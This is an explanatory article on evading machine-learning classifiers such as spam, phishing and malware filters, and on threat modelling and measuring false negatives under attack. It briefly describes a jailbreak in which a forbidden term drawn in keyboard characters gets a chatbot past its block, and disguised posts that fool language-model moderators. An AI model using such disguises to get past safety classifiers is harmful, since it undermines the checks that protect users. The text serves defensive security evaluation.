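# Evasion of machine-learning classifiers by disguised content, and how to defend against it

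## What it means to evade a classifier

A classifier is a program that scores an input and uses the score to assign it to a class. Mail providers use classifiers to filter out spam and phishing (messages and pages that pose as a bank or an employer to steal passwords). Security firms use them to recognise malware, social platforms to find abuse, and schools and publishers to spot machine-written text. Each of these uses sorts content into two classes, harmful and harmless, and some people want their harmful content classed as harmless. They usually cannot tamper with the classifier, so they alter the content until it scores as harmless but still serves its purpose. An advertisement must still sell, for example, and malware must still run. Altering an input in this way after the classifier has been trained is called evasion. It is one branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks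 on programs that learn from data and of defences against them.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described an e-mail filter simple enough to follow by hand. A program split about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones into tokens, which were mostly words but also bits of web code and of the technical headers. It counted how often each token occurred in the two groups and used the counts to calculate the probability that a message containing that token was spam. These tokens are the classifier's features, the measurable properties from which it computes a score. Nobody had to choose them, and the token "ff0000", web code for bright red, turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word.

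For a new message, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie farthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

$$P=\frac{p_1p_2\cdots p_{15}}{p_1p_2\cdots p_{15}+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

The result is called the score. Graham treated a message as spam if it scored above 0.9. A cut-off like this is called a threshold, and the classifier's owner treats any input that scores at or above it as harmful.

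Any decision of this kind has four possible outcomes. Before he tried statistics, Graham wrote rules by hand, and one of them flagged every message that contained the word "click". It caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. For 1,000 messages of each kind, those rates give these counts:

| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 spam messages | 797 (true positives) | 203 (false negatives) |
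| 1,000 legitimate messages | 12 (false positives) | 988 (true negatives) |

A false negative is a harmful input that the classifier lets through, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful inputs let through. A false positive is a harmless input that it flags. The one-word rule had a false-negative rate of 20.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. On Graham's own mail, the statistical filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail.

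Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but produces more false positives. Graham estimated that for most users losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam, so he doubled the token counts from legitimate mail to make the filter less likely to block it. He also remarked that the exact threshold hardly mattered, because few messages scored near the middle. That no longer holds if senders design messages to score there.

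One of Graham's own examples shows that a single added word can be enough. An unusual spam scored 0.9027, just over the threshold. "Madam", "promotion" and "republic", at 0.99 each, raised its score, while words such as "shortest" and "mandatory" lowered it. The programming language name "perl" had a spam probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail. If the sender had added it, it would have replaced the weakest of the fifteen words in the calculation ("valuable", at 0.82), and the score would have fallen to about 0.02. The recipient would have read the same sales pitch with one odd word in it. Graham also printed a spam that actually got past his filter by luck because it was full of programming terms; in evasion, the sender causes this on purpose.

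### Evasion, poisoning and the taxonomies

Poisoning is the attack most easily confused with evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, separates the two by when the adversary acts. A poisoning attack corrupts the training stage, for instance by slipping messages into the data the filter learns from, whereas an evasion attack leaves the training data clean and alters only what the finished classifier receives.

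*Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) reports poisoning experiments on SpamBayes, an open-source statistical spam filter. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable, and a narrower version of the attack stopped victims from receiving a particular message 90% of the time. Poisoning damages the learned model, and the defender has to look for the cause in the training data. A successful evasion leaves no such damage to repair, because the program computed its score exactly as its designer intended.

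The distinction between evasion and poisoning is slightly less clear for filters that keep learning. Graham wanted every mail program to have two delete buttons, one for spam and one for everything else, and to retrain on the results. If a user deletes a disguised spam with the ordinary button, the filter later trains on it as legitimate mail, so a message that evaded the filter also slightly poisons its training data.

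Barreno's thesis also sets out the older taxonomy, which sorts attacks along three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack works through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits the mistakes of the finished classifier.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful inputs through as false negatives, while an availability attack denies people the service, usually by causing false positives.
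- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input, an indiscriminate attack any input from a broad class.

Evasion is an exploratory integrity attack, and it can be targeted or indiscriminate, the two ends of the third axis. Barreno's example is an intruder who reorders or encrypts the contents of network traffic so that a detector no longer recognises it. The attack is targeted if the intruder has one particular intrusion to deliver, and indiscriminate if any that gets past will do. Later authors added privacy to the second axis as a third kind of violation, for attacks that extract confidential information from the classifier.

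NIST's version keeps the violations (availability, integrity, privacy) and adds the capability that each attack requires. It lists evasion as an integrity violation that requires control over the deployed model's inputs. Black-box evasion has a separate entry because it requires only access to the model's outputs. NIST also lists attacks on predictive systems, including classifiers, separately from attacks on systems that generate text or images. When a classifier screens requests to a chatbot, a disguised request therefore belongs on both lists, as evasion of the classifier and as a prompting attack on the chatbot's model.

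The two taxonomies classify the work of Kearns and Li differently. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to that work, which they date to 1988. Barreno, who cites the 1993 publication, describes it as a study of an attacker with arbitrary control over some fraction of the training examples, and classifies it as a causative attack. By NIST's own definitions that would be poisoning, so Barreno's classification looks right, and the history of evasion itself starts with spam.

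### What the adversary knows

The sender in the "perl" example would have needed to know which words occur in Graham's legitimate mail. Which attacks an adversary can use depends on how much they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, architecture and settings. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs, called queries, and see the classifier's output. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between gray-box, such as when an attacker knows which features the classifier uses but has never seen the training data.

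Few spammers have white-box access, but researchers study it to find out how a classifier performs in the worst case. Black-box attacks are more practical. If the classifier returns its score, the attacker can make a small change, check whether the score fell, and continue in the direction that worked. If it returns only the class, the attacker has to search along the boundary between the two classes, which is slower. Even so, recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use white-box access to it to develop a disguise, and send the disguised content to the real target. Disguises that fool the substitute often fool the target too, and researchers have evaded a commercial e-mail filter this way.

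*On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, by Wittel and Wu, points out that spammers can get feedback on their messages, even though e-mail seems to give the sender none. They can test messages against an organisation's filter using an account inside it, and they can include a tiny remote image that lets them detect when a message is opened.

Secrecy gives some protection. Graham argued that if each user's filter is trained on their own mail, a spammer who tunes messages against one filter learns little about the others. But he also held that anyone who proposes a filter must be able to say how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how it worked (the white-box case). Designing for that case is safer, because secrets may leak and attackers can easily get an inside account.

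### From spam filters to language models

Statistical spam filters existed before 2002, but Graham said in an interview published by USENIX that they did not work very well and so led people to conclude that filtering was hopeless. His essay changed that, and spammers adapted within months. In January 2003, Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free mail classifier POPFile, collected their tricks in *The Spammer's Compendium*. They included words split by invisible web code, random words in white type on a white background, letters spaced apart or replaced by digits, and whole messages sent as a picture with no text. All of these tricks make what the recipient sees on the screen differ from what the filter extracts from the file. Graham-Cumming concluded that parsing the message is the hard part of filtering, and that a filter should ignore whatever the user cannot see.

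Such tricks attack the step that turns a message into features. Wittel and Wu (2004) distinguish them from attacks on the statistics, in which the spammer adds text to shift the score. They took one short advertisement that SpamBayes rated as certain spam and added words from a list of common English words, making 1,000 variants for each number of words. With 50 added words, SpamBayes classified 984 of the 1,000 variants as unsure. With 100 it passed 943 as legitimate, and with 200 it passed them all. A second filter, CRM114, caught every variant, and the common words tended to raise its spam score. The test covered only one message and two filters, and Wittel and Wu called for a larger one. Still, the two filters responded so differently that a result against one classifier is rather weak evidence about another.

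The first formal papers appeared at about the same time. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between classifier and adversary, and Lowd and Meek studied which "good words" a spammer should add. Both groups worked with linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature.

Around 2013 two groups, one led by Szegedy and one by Biggio, independently found a general method that also worked on neural networks. It uses the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. An attacker with white-box access computes the gradient, shifts the input a little in the most damaging direction, and repeats. For images, the total shift can be too small for a person to notice but still change the class the network assigns. Szegedy's group called these altered inputs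 adversarial examples, and a large body of research on them has followed.

The method does not carry over directly to text. A pixel can become one shade darker, but a letter or a word can only change into another letter or word, which may alter the meaning. Jia and Liang pioneered work on adversarial text, and many attacks on language models followed. In a recent one, the attacker draws a forbidden term as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot blocks the request when the term is written plainly but answers it when the term is drawn, although a human reader would see the two requests as the same.

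People now try to evade classifiers wherever one blocks something they want. E-mail filters and malware detectors are the oldest examples. In content moderation, the adversaries are often ordinary users who know which words a platform removes. Writers evade detectors of machine-written text by editing or rewording a model's output until it passes as human. The newest examples are classifiers that check the requests sent to a language model, or its answers, and block the dangerous ones. Vassilev and colleagues count attempts to get around such protections among the high-stakes attacks that have emerged as developers try to limit misuse.

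Real attackers often use simpler methods than the research suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose case study NIST summarises, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have computed a gradient.

### Why ordinary test accuracy does not predict performance

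The usual way to test a classifier is to hold back part of the collected data, train on the rest, and count the errors on the part held back. Cross-validation does this several times over with different parts. Both procedures rest on what Barreno calls the stationarity assumption, that the inputs in operation will come from the same distribution as the inputs in the collection. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, spell out how an adversary breaks it. Write $p_{\mathcal D}(X\mid Y)$ for the distribution of features $X$ in the collected data, given the class $Y$, and $p_{\mathrm{ts}}(X\mid Y)$ for the distribution that the classifier meets in operation. Under evasion,

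$$p_{\mathrm{ts}}(X\mid \text{harmless})=p_{\mathcal D}(X\mid \text{harmless}),\qquad p_{\mathrm{ts}}(X\mid \text{harmful})\neq p_{\mathcal D}(X\mid \text{harmful}).$$

People who send harmless mail have no reason to disguise it, so the false-positive rate from an ordinary test should hold up in operation, apart from the slow changes that affect all data. The false-negative rate describes only harmful inputs whose senders had not yet reacted to the classifier, so it is less reliable. SpamBayes gave Wittel and Wu's advertisement the highest possible score, which any ordinary test would have counted as an easy success, but adding 200 common words turned it into a false negative every time. More test data of the same kind would not have revealed this weakness.

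The standard remedy for slow change in data is to retrain the classifier on recent examples. Evasion is a different problem because the data changes in response to the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues explain that methods built for drifting data do not allow for this dependence. Spammers alter their messages because a filter is in use, and an improved filter gives them a reason to alter them again.

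Biggio and colleagues call the usual outcome a reactive arms race, in which the designer waits for new attacks, studies them and retrains. They propose that designers instead simulate plausible attacks before deployment and measure how far performance falls. This makes each of the adversary's moves take more time, skill and money, so the defender has to intervene less often, though they do not expect it to end the race.

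## Describing the adversary and what must survive the disguise

Before simulating attacks on a classifier ahead of deployment, a designer has to decide which adversary to simulate. This is usually done with a threat model, a written statement of what the adversaries want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. A false-negative rate under attack means little without a threat model, because an adversary who may rewrite a whole message can evade nearly any filter, while one who may change only a comma can evade almost none.

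### Goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio and colleagues assume a rational adversary with a goal, some knowledge of the classifier and some power over its data. The adversary picks the attack that best serves the goal, given that knowledge and power. The designer writes down the adversary's goal, knowledge and power, and works out the attack from them.

The adversary's goal is to maximize or minimize a quantity whose form depends on the violation and the specificity in Barreno's taxonomy. A bulk spammer wants the largest possible share of their spam to pass. Someone who wants one finance director's password needs only one message to pass, so a filter that stops 99 variants and lets the hundredth through has failed. These two goals require different measurements of the same filter.

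Knowledge has five parts, and the designer makes a separate assumption about each:

- the training data;
- the set of features;
- the learning algorithm and the kind of decision rule it produces, such as a linear one;
- the parameters of the trained classifier, such as the weight of each word and the threshold;
- the feedback the adversary can get, such as the class of each input they submit.

This list is more precise than the labels "white-box" and "black-box". *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences and found that researchers use these labels inconsistently. In its examples, one white-box attacker knows the training data and another does not. A "gray-box" attacker in a different paper knows almost everything except the training data, and so is nearly the same as the second white-box attacker.

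Capability has four parts: whether the adversary can reach the training data or only the finished classifier's inputs, whether they can change the proportion of harmful inputs, how many inputs of each class they control, and which features they can change and by how much. For evasion, the first three are usually easy to specify because the adversary controls only their own harmful inputs. The fourth takes more thought because some features only change together and some changes ruin the attack. In their spam example, Biggio and colleagues let the adversary insert or disguise up to a maximum number of words per message, then repeat the test with higher maximums, which avoids having to guess the right one.

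The attack strategy follows from these entries and covers how the adversary alters an input and what share of the harmful inputs they alter. Biggio and colleagues have their spammer alter every message, but real traffic includes both disguised and undisguised harmful messages. Suppose senders disguise 20% of phishing messages, and a filter misses 60% of those and 5% of the rest. It then misses 16% overall (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05). The 60% miss rate matters more than the overall rate because senders can disguise a larger share of their messages whenever they like.

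### What a disguise costs

A cap on the number of changes treats every change below the cap as free. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, put a price on each change instead. Let $b$ be the message the spammer would send if there were no filter, described by its features $b_i$. The cost of sending a different message $x$ is

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-b_i|$$

where $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. Deleting the product's name from an advertisement would have a high $a_i$, and deleting most other words a low one. If every $a_i$ equals 1, the cost is simply the number of words added or hidden.

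Lowd and Meek call the adversary's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other message to learn its class. They must find the lowest-cost message that passes, using a number of queries that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every combination of words. If that message is too hard to find, they may settle for one that costs at most $k$ times as much. They need to learn enough about the filter to find such a message, but they don't have to reconstruct the filter.

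For linear classifiers, the difficulty depends on the features. With continuous features, the adversary can get as close to the minimum cost as they like by estimating every weight from queries and then changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. With features that record only whether a word is present, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the class is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

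The adversary can get around this by taking the message that passes and listing every word in which it differs from the spam they want to send. They undo each difference that isn't needed to pass the filter, then look for pairs of differences that a single new one can replace, and repeat. Lowd and Meek prove that when neither step helps any more, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided all changes are equally bad for the adversary.

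They tested this on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, which they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features, and their thresholds let each flag 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated adversary did not know the features and worked from a list of English words. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list, with these medians:

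| Filter | Adversary's word list | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common words | 12 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 9,000 |

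More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% above it. The short lists cut the number of queries by about nine-tenths but required a few extra word changes. The medians somewhat overstate how well the attack works, because they exclude runs in which the adversary could not find a single word that changed the class. This happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to solve this by editing the subject line or starting from different messages.

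On their poster, Lowd and Meek call the method practical and suggest running the queries in parallel. Even the easiest combination in the table takes nine thousand test messages for one disguise, which is a lot. But they designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected an attacker who knows the domain to need far fewer messages.

A 2021 contest supports them, though it used web pages. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each looked the same in a browser but evaded seven detectors, which returned a phishing probability for every page submitted. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the organisers' data, in which four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

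The first of these attacks used the fewest queries, but the two winners who made it did not finish until day 42, the last day of the contest. They had deliberately waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work. One person working alone finished the 608-query attack by day 12. The 9,982 queries probably came from a script that needed little human effort. A threat model that limits only queries would rank these attackers wrongly, so it should also account for working days and skill.

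### From features to real objects

The adversary in Lowd and Meek's theory edits features directly. A real sender edits a message, a page or a program, and the classifier then computes the features. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the space of feature values the feature space and the space of real objects the problem space. A function $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features $x=\varphi(z)$. An attacker who knows which change $\delta$ to the features would lower the score must still produce a working object with the features $x+\delta$, and there is no general procedure for doing this with software.

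Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, illustrate the difficulty using the example of a program that writes to a file. The instruction to write, like a word in a message, has no close neighbour, and replacing it with an instruction to read may stop the malware from working. They also note that appending text to the end of a program file is much easier than adding system calls, so the $a_i$ in Lowd and Meek's terms differ widely.

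Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack:

- Available transformations: the edits that the attacker can make automatically. An attacker might be able to add code to a program, for example, but not remove any.
- Preserved semantics: what has to keep its meaning or function, with a set of automated tests to check it. Tests have to do, because no procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave identically.
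- Plausibility: a person who inspects the result takes it for a normal object of its kind. This usually needs human judges.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the disguise survives whatever cleaning comes before the classifier, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

For a classifier with two classes, a score $s$ and a threshold $\theta$, the attacker looks for a sequence of edits $T$ such that

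$$s\big(\varphi(T(z))\big)<\theta$$

where every edit in $T$ is available, $T(z)$ passes all the tests of function and plausibility, and $A(T(z))=T(z)$ for every cleaning step $A$. The last requirement is stricter than the attacker needs. If cleaning undoes half of a disguise and the remaining half still keeps the score under the threshold, the attack has worked. A tester should therefore run the altered object through the real cleaning step and look at the final score.

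The edits also have side effects. To give a program one feature typical of harmless software, an attacker may have to add a function call, which needs valid parameters and imported code that add further features. The modified program's features are therefore $\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta$, where $\eta$ is the change the attacker did not choose and can raise or lower the classifier's score. An attack that is calculated to barely cross the threshold may fail once somebody builds it, so careful attackers aim well past the threshold.

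Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack exists in feature space. If one does, and the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly and without side effects, a real attack must also exist. Testers can use the first result as a quick screen, since altering lists of numbers is much faster than altering programs. The screen works only if the permitted changes to the numbers cover everything that real edits can do, and even then a failed search does not prove that no attack exists.

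They also checked published attacks from several domains against the four conditions. The text attack they examined preserves meaning by replacing characters with look-alikes and words with others of similar meaning. It supports plausibility with a limit on the number of edits and a user study. It does not explicitly consider preprocessing, so its success rate could be much lower against a filter that first converts look-alike characters to ordinary letters.

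### How well informed is the attacker?

In their experiments on Android malware, Pierazzi and colleagues gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the training data, features, algorithm and parameters. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design. A filter that withstands the best attack a fully informed adversary can make also withstands any adversary with the same powers who knows less.

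Apruzzese and colleagues think that research has concentrated too much on this adversary. They argue that real attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that defenders should spend their money on the most likely attacks. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable signature, and that optimising an adversarial example is cheap by comparison. He saw no reason to prioritise adversarial examples, because many simpler attacks already get through.

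Their main evidence is the study of 100 evasive phishing pages that NIST summarises. The attackers had altered the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped images in 20. The counts for all tactics add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. Phishers have used such tricks for decades.

The study is weaker evidence about sophisticated attackers than about crude ones, because it covers only pages that the detector scored as uncertain. A skilled attacker aims for a score that is clearly harmless, and the study would have excluded a page with such a score. The researchers also searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found only eight results for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning", but the database would not include evasions that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues admit on their slides that they cannot yet prove the claim in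 their title.

In July 2022, the study's detector marked 9,174 inputs as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Most of those the researchers examined were just unlike anything in the training data. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) overstates this result, citing the study as having found over 9,000 phishing websites that evaded the detector.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to network intrusion detection, where outsiders cannot see a model's gradients and have no intended way to query it. The paper concludes that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits in that setting. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the same objection and suggests that an attacker without gradients could make random changes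 and keep the best one at each step. If that is right, gradients mostly help the tester find sooner what a patient attacker would eventually find, and a white-box test is informative even if no attacker ever computes a gradient.

The two sides differ about the attacker's capability as well as its knowledge, and the difference over capability matters more in practice. A test that gives the attacker every parameter of an image classifier but allows only tiny shifts in pixel colour does not cover a phisher who knows nothing about the classifier and deletes the logo. Assuming full knowledge gives the worst case only for the changes that the threat model permits.

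Both tests are therefore worth running, starting with the low-effort tactics. Their results help predict what the filter will miss next week, and if a blurred logo gets past it, no gradient attack is needed to show that it is weak. As Apruzzese and colleagues argue, a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers still has value, because most attackers are poorly informed. The fully informed test then shows how much worse things could get if a skilled attacker decided the target was worth the effort, or sold a tool to unskilled ones.

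### A threat model for a phishing filter

Take an invented company whose mail filter opens every link in an incoming message. It computes features from the linked page's text, code and screenshot, and blocks the message if the score reaches the threshold. The threat model for an ordinary attacker might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Collect staff passwords through a copy of the company's login page; maximise the share of such pages that pass |
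| Training data | Unknown, but the attacker can collect similar phishing pages |
| Features | The attacker knows that text, code and screenshot all count |
| Algorithm and parameters | Unknown |
| Feedback | Pass or block for each test message, within a day |
| Control over inputs | All of the attacker's own pages; no harmless pages and no training data |
| Available changes | Any text, code or image on the page, including removal of the logo; the company's real web address is out of reach |
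| What must survive | The form still delivers the password, and a hurried employee still takes the page for genuine |
| Preprocessing | The filter discards text that a reader cannot see |
| Budget | 1,000 queries and two weeks' work by one skilled person |

The budget comes from the contest, where three of the four successful teams used fewer than 1,000 queries and one person needed at most 12 days. This budget is generous because those teams had to beat seven detectors. To describe a fully informed attacker, the designer changes the entries for training data, features, algorithm and parameters to "known" and keeps the rest. Each entry also determines part of the test. To test the entry on what must survive, a script can type a dummy password into each altered page and check that it arrives, and a few employees can judge whether the page would fool them.

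When designers list the changes an adversary can make, they often wrongly include only those a person would not notice. This habit comes from image research, which uses small changes to a picture as a stand-in for changes that keep its meaning. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on defences mostly studied toy games of this sort, unconnected to any specific security concern. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found it unclear how the standard threat model for neural networks applies to real deployments.

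A phishing page can look different from the genuine one as long as it is believable, because the employee who opens it can't compare the two side by side. Of the 100 evasive pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, 16 had no company name and 13 had no visual logo, and one page they reproduce asks for a "Passwrd". A rule that permits only invisible changes would exclude all the pages with these visible differences from the test. The limit on how much a page can change belongs in the entry on what must survive the disguise.

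The other common mistake is to write "none" under feedback because the filter never shows its score to outsiders. The phishing detector in the same study didn't show its score either, but an attacker could still get feedback by subscribing to the company's security product, putting up a page and waiting to see whether it appeared on the blocklist.

Facebook's spam defences make feedback harder to use. A blocked user usually cannot tell whether the system caught them for automation, a fake account, unusual behaviour or the content itself, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The attacker still gets answers, though. In the invented company, an attacker who controls 50 mailboxes and sends one test message a day to each would use up the budget of 1,000 queries in 20 days.

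## Measuring false negatives under attack

A threat model limits what a simulated attacker may do. A tester disguises a set of harmful messages within those limits, runs them through the filter and counts how many pass. Two testers can report very different figures for the same filter if they set the threshold differently, allow a different number of attempts per message, or disagree on whether to count garbled messages as successes.

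### Setting the threshold before the attack

The most useful single figure is the false-negative rate at a fixed false-positive rate. To get it, the tester first runs the filter on harmless messages only and sorts them by score. If the owner can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the tester sets the threshold so that one harmless message in a thousand scores at or above it. Setting it accurately takes many harmless messages, because a sample of 1,000 would contain about one false positive and could easily contain none or three by chance, whereas 100,000 would contain about 100, give or take 20. The tester then keeps the threshold fixed and runs the harmful messages, first as they are and then disguised.

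If a tester changes the threshold after seeing the disguised messages, the test evaluates a filter that its owner could not have had when the attack began. The change can also hide how much the attack increases false negatives. Biggio and colleagues tested a system that combines a fingerprint match and a face match into one score. They set its threshold to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. Here, a false negative is an accepted impostor. They then simulated impostors with a perfect copy of one trait by giving each impostor the genuine user's score for that trait. At the same threshold, the system accepted 10% of impostors who had copied the face and about 70% of those who had copied the fingerprint.

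The system still accepted 90% of genuine users, since the attack did not involve them. If the tester had made it stricter until only one impostor in 1,000 got in again, the false-negative rate would have looked unchanged, but the system would have locked out more genuine users. Biggio and colleagues say that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic, but the argument about the threshold doesn't depend on that assumption.

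Early in a project there may be no agreed threshold yet. Designers then often use the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic), which plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under the whole curve is a common summary, but most of it comes from false-positive rates that no mail provider would accept. Biggio and colleagues therefore count only the part up to 10%:

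$$\mathrm{AUC}_{10\%}=\int_0^{0.1}\mathrm{TPR}(f)\,df$$

Here $f$ is the false-positive rate and $\mathrm{TPR}(f)$ is the share of harmful inputs caught at that rate. A perfect classifier has an area of 0.1, random guessing has 0.005, and a classifier that catches nothing until it flags more than a tenth of harmless mail has 0. Even a 10% limit is high, because two filters with the same area can differ greatly in how much they catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The area is useful for comparing designs at an early stage. Once the owner has chosen a threshold, the false-negative rate at that threshold is more informative.

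### From rates to numbers of messages

Biggio and colleagues model the mixture of disguised and undisguised harmful messages with a yes-or-no variable that records whether the sender altered each one. If senders disguise a share $a$ of harmful messages, and the filter misses a share $m_d$ of those and $m_u$ of the rest, the overall false-negative rate is

$$a\,m_d+(1-a)\,m_u$$

Take an invented mail provider that handles 1,000,000 messages a day. Of these, 20,000 are harmful, and senders have disguised 2,000 of the harmful ones, so $a$ is 0.1. The provider is considering two thresholds:

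| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised harmful messages that pass (of 18,000) | 900 (5%) | 360 (2%) |
| Disguised harmful messages that pass (of 2,000) | 1,200 (60%) | 600 (30%) |
| All harmful messages that pass | 2,100 | 960 |
| False alarms (of 980,000 harmless messages) | 980 (0.1%) | 9,800 (1%) |

At the higher threshold, the overall false-negative rate is 10.5%. Disguised messages make up a tenth of harmful messages but more than half of those the classifier misses.

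Lowering the threshold stops another 1,140 harmful messages and flags another 8,820 harmless ones, nearly eight for each additional harmful message stopped. This isn't worthwhile if losing a legitimate message is worse than receiving a spam message. It might be worthwhile for phishing, particularly if staff can retrieve flagged mail from a folder. The choice also depends on how many senders use the disguise. If all of them did, 12,000 harmful messages would pass at the higher threshold and 6,000 at the lower, so lowering it would add about 1.5 false alarms for each additional harmful message stopped.

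Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, hardly changes across these cases. At the higher threshold, 1,000 harmful messages would pass without disguises, and accuracy would be 99.80%. With disguises, 2,100 pass and accuracy is 99.69%. A filter that passes everything would reach 98%. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, calls accuracy unrealistic and misleading for judging spam filters.

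Researchers who attack text classifiers often report accuracy under attack, the accuracy left after the attacker has altered every input they can. This measure makes sense for tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, where the two classes are about the same size and an attacker might want either error. For a filter, the tester should compute accuracy under attack on harmful messages alone, where it equals one minus the false-negative rate.

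The proportion of harmful messages also varies more than a single test set can show. According to Fawcett, spam made up 16.6% to 88.2% of the messages in different research collections, and its daily proportion in one person's mail ranged from 32% to 90% over one month. A filter's false-positive and false-negative rates don't depend on this proportion, but the numbers of errors do. A filter that beats another on mail with 80% spam can therefore do worse than the other on mail with 40% spam.

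Researchers seldom know the cost of each type of error either. The organisers of a 2003 data-mining contest capped false positives at 1% without giving a reason. At the hypothetical provider, that cap would allow 9,800 false alarms a day. Fawcett wants researchers to show how a filter performs over a range of costs. Publishing both error rates at several thresholds would let owners calculate the cost of errors on their own traffic.

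### Attack success rate and matched pairs

The false-negative rate under attack includes messages that the filter would have missed anyway. The attack success rate leaves these out. It is the share of harmful inputs caught before alteration that pass after it with their meaning or function intact. At the invented provider's higher threshold, 5% of harmful messages pass undisguised and 60% pass disguised. If every disguised message keeps its meaning, and the disguise never makes the filter catch a message it would have missed, the attack success rate is

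$$\frac{m_d-m_u}{1-m_u}=\frac{0.60-0.05}{0.95}\approx 58\%$$

The attack success rate is the better measure for comparing disguises, and the false-negative rate for estimating what recipients will see.

To measure attack success directly, a tester needs each message in both original and disguised form. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such pairs from 980 Chinese posts by rewriting characters as their component parts or with look-alike symbols. They then had 12 recent language models moderate both versions, which gave 176,916 paired results. The disguises raised the false-negative rate by 6.1 percentage points, but the models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original text. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so many decisions that had been wrong must have become right. Those corrections do little to help a defender, because an attacker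 who gets feedback will keep the disguises that evade detection and drop the ones that don't.

The 75.7% also includes errors that let no abuse through. The models chose among four labels, two of them harmful, and in some of the lost decisions they only mistook one kind of abuse for another. The labels were debatable too. Two annotators independently labelled every post, and their agreement was only 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers settled the differences afterwards. The false-positive rate rose by 4.7 points because Wang and colleagues disguised harmless posts as well. A platform would probably see a smaller increase, since people who write harmless posts have little reason to disguise them.

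### How much change, and how many tries

An attack success rate applies to one budget, meaning the amount the attacker may change. A security evaluation curve plots performance over a range of budgets, starting with an ordinary test at zero changes. In the spam experiment by Biggio and colleagues, $\mathrm{AUC}_{10\%}$ fell to zero once the attacker could change 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the filter.

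Two such curves can cross, so the design that does best without an attack may not do best under one. Biggio and colleagues found this with a network intrusion detector whose training data an attacker could poison. One setting of the detector was slightly better than another with no attack, but became worse once about 1% of the training data came from the attacker. Designers should therefore compare curves at the attack budget in their threat model.

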